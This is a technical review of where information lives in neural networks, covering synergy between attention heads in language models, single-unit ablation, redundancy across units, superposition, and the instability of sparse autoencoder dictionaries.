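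The measures scale in the sense that they need few terms, but each calculation of v̄ still involves the joint activity of nearly all the units, and a finite dataset covers very few of their possible patterns. Other researchers have dealt with large networks by sampling random subsets of units. When the target is a whole image, the measures also can't show which properties of the image the units encode redundantly.

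### A synergistic core in language models

For language models, researchers have so far mostly measured pairs of larger components. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They also studied DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts, and there they used the experts instead of the heads. Their procedure was as follows:

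1. Give the model prompts from six categories, from correcting grammar to imagining a sport on Mars, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every generated token, record the length of each head's output vector. This reduces the head's activity to a single number.
3. For each pair of heads, take the information that their activities at one token provide about both activities at the next token, and decompose it. The method, integrated information decomposition, splits the information by how the pair carries it at both times, which gives 16 parts.
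4. Use two of the parts. Information that is synergistic at both tokens counts as synergy, and information that is redundant at both counts as redundancy.
5. Average each head's synergy and redundancy over all its partners, rank the heads on both, and subtract one rank from the other.

In all these models, heads or experts in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. The researchers call the middle layers a synergistic core, by analogy with a similar pattern in the human brain. In checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

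Removing heads or experts in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of components also reduced accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant ones.

The researchers also trained only half of the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, training the more synergistic half led to higher accuracy than training the more redundant half or a random half. With supervised training on example solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation while supervised training promotes memorisation, but they used different datasets for the two methods, which might explain the contrast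 instead.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a separate group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern with the same kind of pairwise measure. When Qwen3-8B solved school mathematics problems, its most synergistic heads were in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, removing synergistic heads reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing random heads and then redundant heads. However, when they measured only the feed-forward networks, synergy increased gradually with depth, and the clear peak in the middle layers appeared only when they included attention.

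These experiments are good evidence that the heads with high scores matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy. Most of those heads are in the middle layers, so comparing them with heads from anywhere in the model also compares the middle layers with the rest. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layer would better separate the effect of synergy from that of layer position. Riedl and Rosas call the core "causally necessary" for tasks that require integration, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons can support.

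### What pairs of heads leave out

Riedl and Rosas stress that the results concern only synergy within pairs. A group of heads could carry information together even if none of its pairs does, as with the XOR of three units. Pairwise scores also can't establish whether the rest of the model has the same information, which v̄ measures. A few results exist for larger groups. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that triples of heads in early layers are redundant, not synergistic. But it relies on an approximation, and the pairwise studies also found redundancy in early layers.

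Another problem is that the definition of redundancy is contested. The methods section of the synergistic-core study gives Williams and Beer's definition, but Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using a simpler one, the smaller of the two mutual informations. Both definitions can give positive synergy even when no information is being combined. Suppose two heads are independent and each repeats its own value, 0 or 1, at the next token. The target is the pair of next values, as in the shape-and-colour example, and both definitions give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Integrated information decomposition also splits the next values, so its scores differ from these, but the same ambiguity may affect them. Some of the synergy in the middle layers might therefore come from heads that are steady and independent of each other.

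The measurements also capture little of what the heads represent. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a head's output vector is a crude summary, because two outputs of the same length can point in different directions. The target is the heads' own next activity, not a property of the text, so a high score can't show whether two heads jointly encode sentiment, grammar or something without a name.

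## Whether information has a location in the network

A statement like "this unit stores the shape" can be true in one sense and false in another. Take the earlier three-unit network (units 1 and 3 output the shape, unit 2 outputs shape XOR colour), with later layers that name the shape by reading only unit 1. Where the shape is located depends on the question:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
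| Can a reader get the shape from this unit alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does removing this unit destroy the layer's information about shape? | No | No | No |
| Does the network read the shape from this unit? | Yes | No | No |

Probes and the average redundancy r̄ address the first question, the average vulnerability v̄ addresses the second, and researchers mostly use ablation to answer the third. Much of the dispute about single units comes from using evidence on one question to support a claim about another.

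### Early evidence on single units

In the early 2010s, researchers often interpreted a unit by finding the images that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that this works just as well for random directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. With handwritten digits, the top images for a unit might share a round stroke at the top, while those for a random direction might share a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaningful information is in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

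However, they judged the images by eye, and a few images from the extreme end of almost any direction will probably have something in common. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) used a stricter test, which compares the image regions where a unit responds with regions that people labelled with a concept. Randomly rotating AlexNet's representation, so that each new axis is a mixture of the old units, made the match significantly worse. A rotation is reversible, so it doesn't change the layer's mutual information with anything, or what a linear probe could read from the whole layer. It only changes what someone can read from one unit at a time. AlexNet's units therefore differ from random directions, perhaps because ReLU acts on each unit separately.

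In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested how much networks depend on single units. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, which forced networks to memorise, and then silenced increasing numbers of randomly chosen units. Training accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels. They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Silencing units harmed the five networks that generalised best less than the five that generalised worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so silencing random units is more likely to remove something the network needs.

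They also gave each unit a score for class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average for the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. If information about classes were located in selective units, silencing those units should do the most damage. But the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a digit classifier and −0.428 in CIFAR-10 networks, where more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that methods that interpret them may be misleading.

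### Why selective units seemed unimportant

Units in different layers are hard to compare. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small fully connected networks and ranked their units by mutual information with the class. Individual units in the first layer usually had little information about the class, but all later layers depended on them. Individual units in deeper layers had more information, but much of it seemed redundant. When they ranked all the units of a digit classifier together and removed the least informative first, they removed mostly first-layer units, which did more damage than removing units at random.

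Within a single layer of Amjad and colleagues' ReLU networks, however, removing the most informative units generally did the most damage. They call this reversal an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

This can't fully explain the earlier result. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found that the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, while the later layers showed no relationship. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales units' activations during training. Amjad and colleagues also found only a weak relationship within layers when they trained with batch normalisation.

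Average accuracy can also hide a unit's effect on particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) examined an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Silencing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the net loss.

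For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some large drops are expected by chance in the worst of 365 classes, but chance wouldn't explain why the damaged classes match what the unit responds to. For example, silencing a unit that responds to waterfalls mainly hurt recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Silencing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class.

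Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) similarly describes classifiers whose units break scene recognition down into visual concepts that matter for each scene.

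### Random subsets of a layer

A random selection of a layer's units can be nearly as useful as the whole layer, even if a few units matter a lot for bedrooms. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested random selections from the second-to-last layer of networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a new linear probe on the selected units for a different task and compared it with a probe on the whole layer. With 20% of the 2,048 units in a ResNet50, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. Different random selections gave nearly the same accuracy, so the redundancy is spread throughout the layer.

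The following shares of randomly chosen units were enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The last two tasks are recognising 102 kinds of flowers and 37 breeds of pets.

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
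| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

For CIFAR-10, these shares all equal about 100 to 200 units, so the wide layers look more redundant mostly because they have more units. The same isn't true of flowers, which required about 190 units in the ViT and 1,600 in the ResNet50. When the last hidden layer had only 8 units, almost all of them were necessary.

Networks also had more redundancy if they were trained on a larger version of ImageNet or on images deliberately altered to fool them (adversarial training). Dropout made almost no difference, although it had greatly reduced vulnerability in the five-unit layers of the digit classifier. A layer with 2,048 units may already have so much redundancy that dropout can't add much.

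Nanda and colleagues compared k random units with the layer's top k principal components, which capture as much of its variation as any k directions can. The random units did worse when k was below about 20% of the layer's width, and about as well above that. The random units also did clearly better than k random directions, which seems to be further evidence that units and random directions aren't interchangeable. But every probe had the same learning rate and number of training steps, so the probes may simply have learned more slowly from random directions.

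When Nanda and colleagues dropped units from a layer, most of the loss in accuracy was in a few classes. A random fifth of a layer's units can therefore be nearly as accurate as the whole layer on average but much worse at recognising some classes.

### Copies in wide networks

A new probe can find information that the network's own output layer wouldn't get from the same units. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, avoided this problem by not retraining anything. They kept a random chunk of w units in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and let the existing output weights do the rest. Above a certain chunk size, the test error followed a simple law:

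error(w) − error_∞ ∝ w^(−1/2)

Here error_∞ is the error of the averaged outputs of 20 of the widest networks. Quadrupling the number of units therefore halves the error in excess of error_∞. Whole networks whose last layer has w units follow about the same law, so a chunk of a wide network performs much like a narrower network trained on its own.

The threshold was about 50 of 512 units for telling odd from even digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. Chunks of about this size were also the smallest that could classify nearly all the training images correctly. Below the threshold, adding units reduced the error faster than the law predicts, because each one still contributed something new.

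Doimo and colleagues call chunks above the threshold "clones". A linear map from one clone can reconstruct the activations of the whole layer with an R² close to 1, and the remaining errors are almost uncorrelated between units. On this account, the 512 units of the CIFAR-10 network amount to about five noisy copies of the same representation, and the output layer averages over them. Each copy is a group of about 100 units, which can all differ from one another.

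The exponent of −1/2 is consistent with error shrinking like the uncertainty of an average of independent measurements. The exponent alone isn't conclusive, because earlier work found an excess error proportional to 1/w in networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The reconstructions are more direct evidence of copying.

Clones also don't always form. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay had none, and neither did networks whose training stopped before they had fitted all the training images. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer still got about 8% of the training images wrong, and even a chunk of 4,096 units couldn't reconstruct everything relevant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Nanda and colleagues, who trained a new probe for each subset, tolerated some loss of accuracy, and mostly used tasks easier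 than ImageNet.

### Redundancy in the images themselves

Perhaps this redundancy comes mostly from the images rather than the network. Two units that respond to different parts of the image signal may both have information about the label because each part is enough to identify the object.

Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, found that much of the information needed to classify an image is repeated across its frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which make up broad areas of light and dark, to high frequencies, which make up fine detail. The researchers removed all but one band of frequencies from ImageNet's images and trained a network on what was left. The network classified more than 65% of test images correctly using a high band that left the images unrecognisable to people.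 Accuracy was above 60% for every band they tried, and random selections of frequencies also worked well. They found similar redundancy in tasks such as estimating depth and motion.

The redundancy has limits. When they instead divided CIFAR-10 images by principal components, the band with the least variation gave only 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Partial information decomposition on pairs of bands also showed a lot of redundancy and synergy but little unique information outside the main components. However, that calculation treats images and labels as jointly Gaussian, which is impossible because the label has only ten possible values.

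Redundant input probably explains part of the redundancy in hidden layers, and it may be one reason the number of units needed varies so much between tasks. It can't be the whole explanation, because redundancy also depends on how the network is trained. Doimo and colleagues trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 images with and without weight decay, and clones formed only with weight decay. Adversarial training also changed how many units of a ResNet50 were enough for the same task.

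Ramesh and colleagues also tested networks trained on complete images by removing some frequencies from the test images. Without the low frequencies, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes. A network trained on the high frequencies reached 65%, so they contained useful information, but the network trained on complete images couldn't use them alone. The researchers conclude that networks largely ignore high frequencies. That is plausible, but an image without low frequencies looks very different from the training images, so a network could fail on it even if it normally uses fine detail as a supplement.

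### What ablations and probes get wrong

Ablating one unit at a time undercounts the units that a network uses. Suppose the later layers of the three-unit network average units 1 and 3 and output "circle" if the result is above 0.25. Ablating either unit leaves an average of 0.5 for circles and 0 for squares, so every output stays correct. Someone who tested each unit separately would conclude that neither matters, but the network uses both and fails if both are ablated. Amjad and colleagues report that removing many units together often does more damage than the separate removals combined.

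Another reason for undercounting is that the rest of the network may react to the damage. In language models, researchers call this self-repair: after they ablate one attention head, heads in later layers may change their outputs in a way that makes up for part of the loss. A small example shows how this can happen without any mechanism for detecting damage. Let a later unit compute

r = max(0, u3 − u1)

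and let the network's answer be u1 + r. Since u1 and u3 both equal the shape, r is always 0 in the intact network, and the answer comes entirely from u1. If someone silences unit 1, r becomes equal to u3 and the answer is still right. To find out what unit 1 normally contributes, one has to silence it while holding r at the value it had before, and then the answer is 0 for every picture. The ablations of heads in the synergistic-core experiments may therefore understate what some heads normally do.

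Ablation can also exaggerate how much the network depends on the information a unit carries. Fixing a unit at any constant value removes all of that information, so the choice of constant shouldn't matter if the damage came only from lost information. But Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. Some of the damage must therefore come from giving later layers combinations of activations that they don't normally receive.

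Probes tend to overcount the locations of information. If the 2,048 units of the ResNet50 are divided into five random groups that don't overlap, a probe on any one group recognises CIFAR-10 classes about as well as a probe on the whole layer. The same information then has five locations, and a different division would give five others, though the network wasn't trained to use the information for this task. Similarly, a new network can recognise the object in an image from its high frequencies, although an ordinary network fails without the low ones.

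### Localisation claims that survive

Some claims about location hold up if they specify the network and the output. For example, a particular AlexNet may need a particular unit to recognise many of the bedrooms it normally recognises. Removing the unit causes a large, specific loss that fits what the unit responds to. This doesn't imply that the rest of the layer lacks information about bedrooms, because a retrained output layer might recover it from other units. The claim can also be true even if the unit misses some beds or responds to other things.

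Claims about groups of units can be stronger. In the third hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues found about 70 active units. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had almost no effect. It is fair to say that the information the network uses in that layer is in those 70 units. In the next layer, they had to remove about 250 units to stop the network from classifying, but 100 of these were enough for full accuracy. The smallest sufficient group there is probably not unique, so naming one such group as the location would be arbitrary. The same is true of wide layers with clones, where the most one can say is that almost any random group above a certain size is enough.

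The safest claims are about entire layers. If every path from the input to the output goes through a layer, that layer must contain all the input information the output depends on, however it is distributed among the units.

The location of information in a network can be a direction in activation space rather than a set of units. A later layer reads weighted sums of activations, so it can read a direction that involves every unit as easily as it can read one unit. Silencing single units may then do little damage, even if the network depends entirely on that direction.

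## Codes with more features than units

If a feature can be a direction in activation space, a layer may have more features than units. A layer with N units can have at most N directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than units by using overlapping directions. It is a leading explanation for polysemantic units, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

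### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has two units and three features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Each feature has its own direction, and the directions are 120° apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's representation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later layer computes a weighted sum of the two activations, using the feature's direction as the weights, and then applies ReLU.

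| Present | Activations | Weighted sums | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The unwanted −0.5 is called interference. ReLU removes it when only one feature is present. When two are present, interference halves both readings, and when all three are present, the features cancel out. Unit 1's activation goes up with feature 1 and down with the other two, so the unit responds to three features that may be unrelated.

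The layer could instead give features 1 and 2 a unit each and drop feature 3. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The best constant guess for feature 3 is p, and the average squared error is p(1 − p). With the three overlapping directions, that error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

| p | Three overlapping directions | Two units, third feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
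| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.250 |

So superposition is better here only if the features are sparse, which means that each is usually absent.

Larger layers have less interference. Two random directions in a layer with N units typically have a cosine of about 1/√N, or 0.016 for 4,096 units. If K features with random directions are present, each reading is off by about √(K/N), which is 0.125 for 64 features. The typical error therefore depends on how many features are present at once, not on how many the layer can represent.

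Elhage and colleagues trained toy models of this kind in 2022. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compared the results with an optimal code. If a feature is absent a fraction S of the time and takes H bits to describe when present, then relative to a feature that is always present, it needs only this much space:

R = 1 − S + h(S)/H

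Here h(S) is the entropy of whether the feature is present. With S = 0.9 and H = 16, R is 0.13, so nearly eight such features fit into the space of one. For large H, R is approximately 1 − S. This approximation fitted the toy models well, except where training had produced a less efficient arrangement.

Features can interfere without any loss of information. In the example, the eight combinations of three features produce seven different representations, because only "none" and "all three" coincide. Making d1 slightly longer would separate those too. The layer would then be injective, and a flexible decoder could recover every feature, but one limited to a single weighted sum and a ReLU would still make errors.

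### Mixed units without superposition

A unit can respond to several features even without superposition. Suppose two units output (s + c)/√2 and (c − s)/√2, where s is the shape and c the colour. Both units respond to both properties, but rotating the axes by 45° gives each property its own axis. In superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature, because there are more features than axes.

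A unit may also respond to a single property that the observer doesn't recognise. For example, the earlier unit for shape XOR colour is active for blue squares and red circles, which may seem to have little in common.

Training can also produce mixed units when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units on a formula that is true if both inputs are true in at least one of eight pairs. The trained network used several units for each pair, and these sets overlapped. The pair x3 and x11 used units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while x9 and x13 used units 0, 6, 8 and 14. Unit 4 responded to four pairs.

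In this combinatorial account, a feature is a set of units that all do the same calculation. Every unit in the set for x3 and x11 computes roughly

max(0, x3 + x11 − b)

which is large only if both inputs are true. If x3 and x4 are true instead, which is not one of the eight pairs, only units 0 and 4 respond together, and a unit with a negative output weight helps to cancel them. Because the sets overlap only partly, the network can tell the pairs apart even though single units can't.

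Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent finds overlapping sets because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. They could also read the formula from the weights alone, by taking the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matching each input with the other input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. With enough training data, this nearly always gave the whole formula. The evidence is limited to small networks, mostly with one hidden layer and trained on logical formulas.

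### How a sparse autoencoder works

To read features in superposition, one first has to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, usually as follows:

1. Encode. Take the activations x of a layer and compute a value for each of D elements, where D is usually much larger than the number of units: z = max(0, Wx + b).
2. Keep few elements active. One way is to penalise the sum of the values. Another, called TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
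3. Rebuild. Each element i has a direction dᵢ in activation space, and these directions form the dictionary. The reconstruction is x′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ.
4. Compute the loss and adjust the weights to reduce it. With the penalty, the loss is ‖x − x′‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, where λ sets how much sparsity matters. TopK mainly needs the first term.

After training, researchers look at the inputs that activate an element and try to describe what they have in common.

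Suppose an autoencoder for the earlier example has the dictionary d1, d2 and d3 and uses the same directions to encode. It perfectly reconstructs any input with only one feature. If features 1 and 2 are both present, it gives each a value of 0.5, so its reconstruction is half as long as it should be. A slower method that searches for the sparsest exact reconstruction would find the correct value of 1 for each. If all three features are present, even this method fails, because the three directions sum to (0, 0) and the sparsest reconstruction of (0, 0) uses no features.

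### The case that sparse coding recovers real variables

In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues argue that such a dictionary can be more than a convenient description. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate each image, and that sparse coding can recover these variables from a network's activations. Their argument has three stages, which they kept in the journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026).

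The first stage concerns identifiability, or whether the data determine the hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about a continuous network with a linear classifier on top. By this theorem, the representation is a linear function of the hidden variables if the data arise in a certain way and training reaches the lowest possible loss. The layer can then mix the variables only in weighted sums, which would rule out a unit for shape XOR colour. As an illustration, Klindt and colleagues added an image network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball, and the sum was close to the representation of a picture with both. The result was significant across ten such examples, but not when they added pixels instead of representations.

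The second stage uses compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of V variables are present at once, N units are enough to recover them, with high probability, when N exceeds a constant times

K log(V/K)

For 10 variables out of a million, the formula gives about 115 before multiplying by the constant. The formula applies when the directions are known. In practice, one also has to learn the set of directions, called the dictionary, by alternately finding sparse values with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the values fixed. Under suitable conditions, the result is unique except for the order and scale of the dictionary's elements.

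Nobody knows the true variables in a real network, so the third stage tests whether people can make sense of the elements. In a word intrusion test, participants might see "one, two, three, elephant" and pick the word that doesn't belong. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which precision on an interpretability task was 46% for ordinary compressed word vectors and 92% for sparse ones. Using such scores as evidence of recovery assumes that the true variables are easier to interpret than mixtures of them, and recovering those variables is different from matching human concepts.

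The stages don't fit together completely. The theorem in the first stage requires as many units as variables, so it doesn't cover superposition, the reason for the second stage. It also treats the variables as dense points on a sphere, whereas compressed sensing needs them to be sparse. Some variables, like an object's orientation, form a circle and can't be represented by a single direction. And a representation that just adds up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge these gaps.

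The encoders of sparse autoencoders are also too simple for optimal recovery, and more complex encoders can do better. In the example with three features, element 1 should equal 1 at the points (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), where feature 1 is present alone or with one other feature. These points aren't on a line, so a weighted sum followed by ReLU can equal 1 at all three only if it is constant, and then it would also equal 1 when feature 1 is absent.

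### Counting features by entropy

If an autoencoder finds features in superposition, it may be possible to count them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each element's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

F = e^H(p), ψ = F/N

H(p) is the entropy of the shares, calculated with natural logarithms. F is the number of effective features, and ψ is the number of effective features per unit. If four elements have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, like the letters in Shannon's example, F is 3.36, compared with 4 if the shares were equal. In a layer with two units, ψ would be 1.68, and any value above 1 counts as superposition.

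Bereska and colleagues tested this on 100 toy models that represent 20 features with five units. The values they got from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights. When they reduced the number of dimensions in networks that reverse or sort sequences, ψ rose to about 1 and then stopped, and further reduction made the networks fail. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse enough to overlap.

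Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, especially in narrow networks. The researchers think this happens because protecting a feature from dropout by spreading it over more units leaves less room for others. Dropout can therefore make units more polysemantic while reducing superposition.

Adversarial training had less uniform effects. In image classifiers with two classes, it raised the number of effective features to as much as twice the original value, while with ten classes it lowered the number by up to 60%. The increases conflict with a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that interference makes networks easier to fool, which would mean that adversarial training should reduce superposition. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, and the number in late layers rose to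 as much as four times the original. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and removes features from networks without it. They can't explain some results, such as networks that gained features with mild adversarial training and lost them with stronger training.

They describe F as the smallest number of units that could encode the features without interference. This is true only if every feature needs its own unit, since a single unit with precise enough activations could distinguish any finite number of combinations. F also doesn't depend on the angles between the directions, so it measures how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary, not how much information is lost. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary, but it levelled off with a stronger one. They recommend using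 F to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count.

### Reading redundancy from eigenvalues

Marshall and Kirchner's method needs no dictionary. They calculate the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the layer's principal components. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are tiny, the activations vary mostly along a few directions, which suggests a redundant code. If the eigenvalues decline slowly, that suggests a code that uses most of the space.

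The k-th largest eigenvalue is approximated as proportional to k^α, so a more negative α means a faster decline. In an image autoencoder built on a ResNet, α was slightly below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle layers, and −1 or lower in the final layers. By this measure, the middle layers were the least redundant. In the language model GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 in all layers.

More dropout generally made α more negative, and Marshall and Kirchner explain why such redundancy is useful. If each of n layers loses a fraction D of its units, the remaining capacity is proportional to (1 − D)^n without error correction, but can be proportional to 1 − D with it. For ten layers and D = 0.2, that is 11% compared with 80%. Bereska and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a more redundant code has room for fewer features.

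However, covariances reveal only linear redundancy. Suppose two units output independent fair bits and a third outputs their XOR. Any two units determine the third, but every pair is uncorrelated, so all three eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and the code appears to have no redundancy. The method also can't count features in superposition, because a layer never has more eigenvalues than units.

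### Different dictionaries for the same network

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data can give different dictionaries, so the set of features it finds is not unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the elements of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between their encoder directions and the cosine between their decoder directions were both at least 0.7. In a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 elements, 42% were shared. In one of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000, 30% were. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the elements in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, and some of the unshared elements were easy to interpret.

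Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 elements. They called an element stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They also compared several kinds of autoencoder with similar numbers of active elements:

| Type | Active elements | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
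|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The TopK version left almost 11% of the variance unexplained. Raising the number of active elements from 32 to 80 reduced the unexplained variance from 13.8% to 9.8%, but increased the share of unstable elements from 5.3% to 11.8%. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of elements were still unstable.

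Removing unstable elements changed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable elements to allow for their being active less often. Although the individual directions changed between runs, together they covered nearly the same part of activation space, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. In simulated data, features confined to such a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others nearly always did. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable element.

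They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few elements were stable, but automatic explanations of the elements could still score well. Stability in the trained model is therefore evidence of structure learned in training, while a plausible explanation alone is not.

A dictionary may be stable because of the method used to train it. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that makes dictionaries more similar across seeds, but attributes the gains of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to starting all runs from the same weights. Dictionaries for other networks may also be much less stable than those for GPT-2. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, matched elements from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. The study's measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable, but it compared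 separately trained physics networks, not dictionaries for the same network.

A dictionary's features also change with its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 elements for GPT-2. Adding certain elements from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed some information. But larger dictionaries don't simply add missing features. Another sparse autoencoder, trained on a dictionary's own directions, showed that many elements were combinations. An element for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

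The pressure towards sparsity can explain this. Leask and colleagues give the example of three shapes and three colours. A dictionary with six elements needs two of them to represent a blue square, while one with nine can use a single "blue square" element. Similarly, with three features in two dimensions, a fourth element at (0.5, 0.87) would allow the autoencoder to reconstruct features 1 and 2 together with one active element. The autoencoder would then score better on its training objective, even though the layer has only three features.

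### Choosing by description length

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features that a model uses. On this view, the dictionary's elements are at least partly a product of how the analyst compresses the activations. One reply is that some compressions are objectively better than others. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) proposed choosing a dictionary's size and sparsity by minimum description length (MDL). In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), the best model is the one with the shortest total description length, which covers the model as well as the data, as in Voita and Titov's measure for probes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied this idea to sparse autoencoders in 2024.

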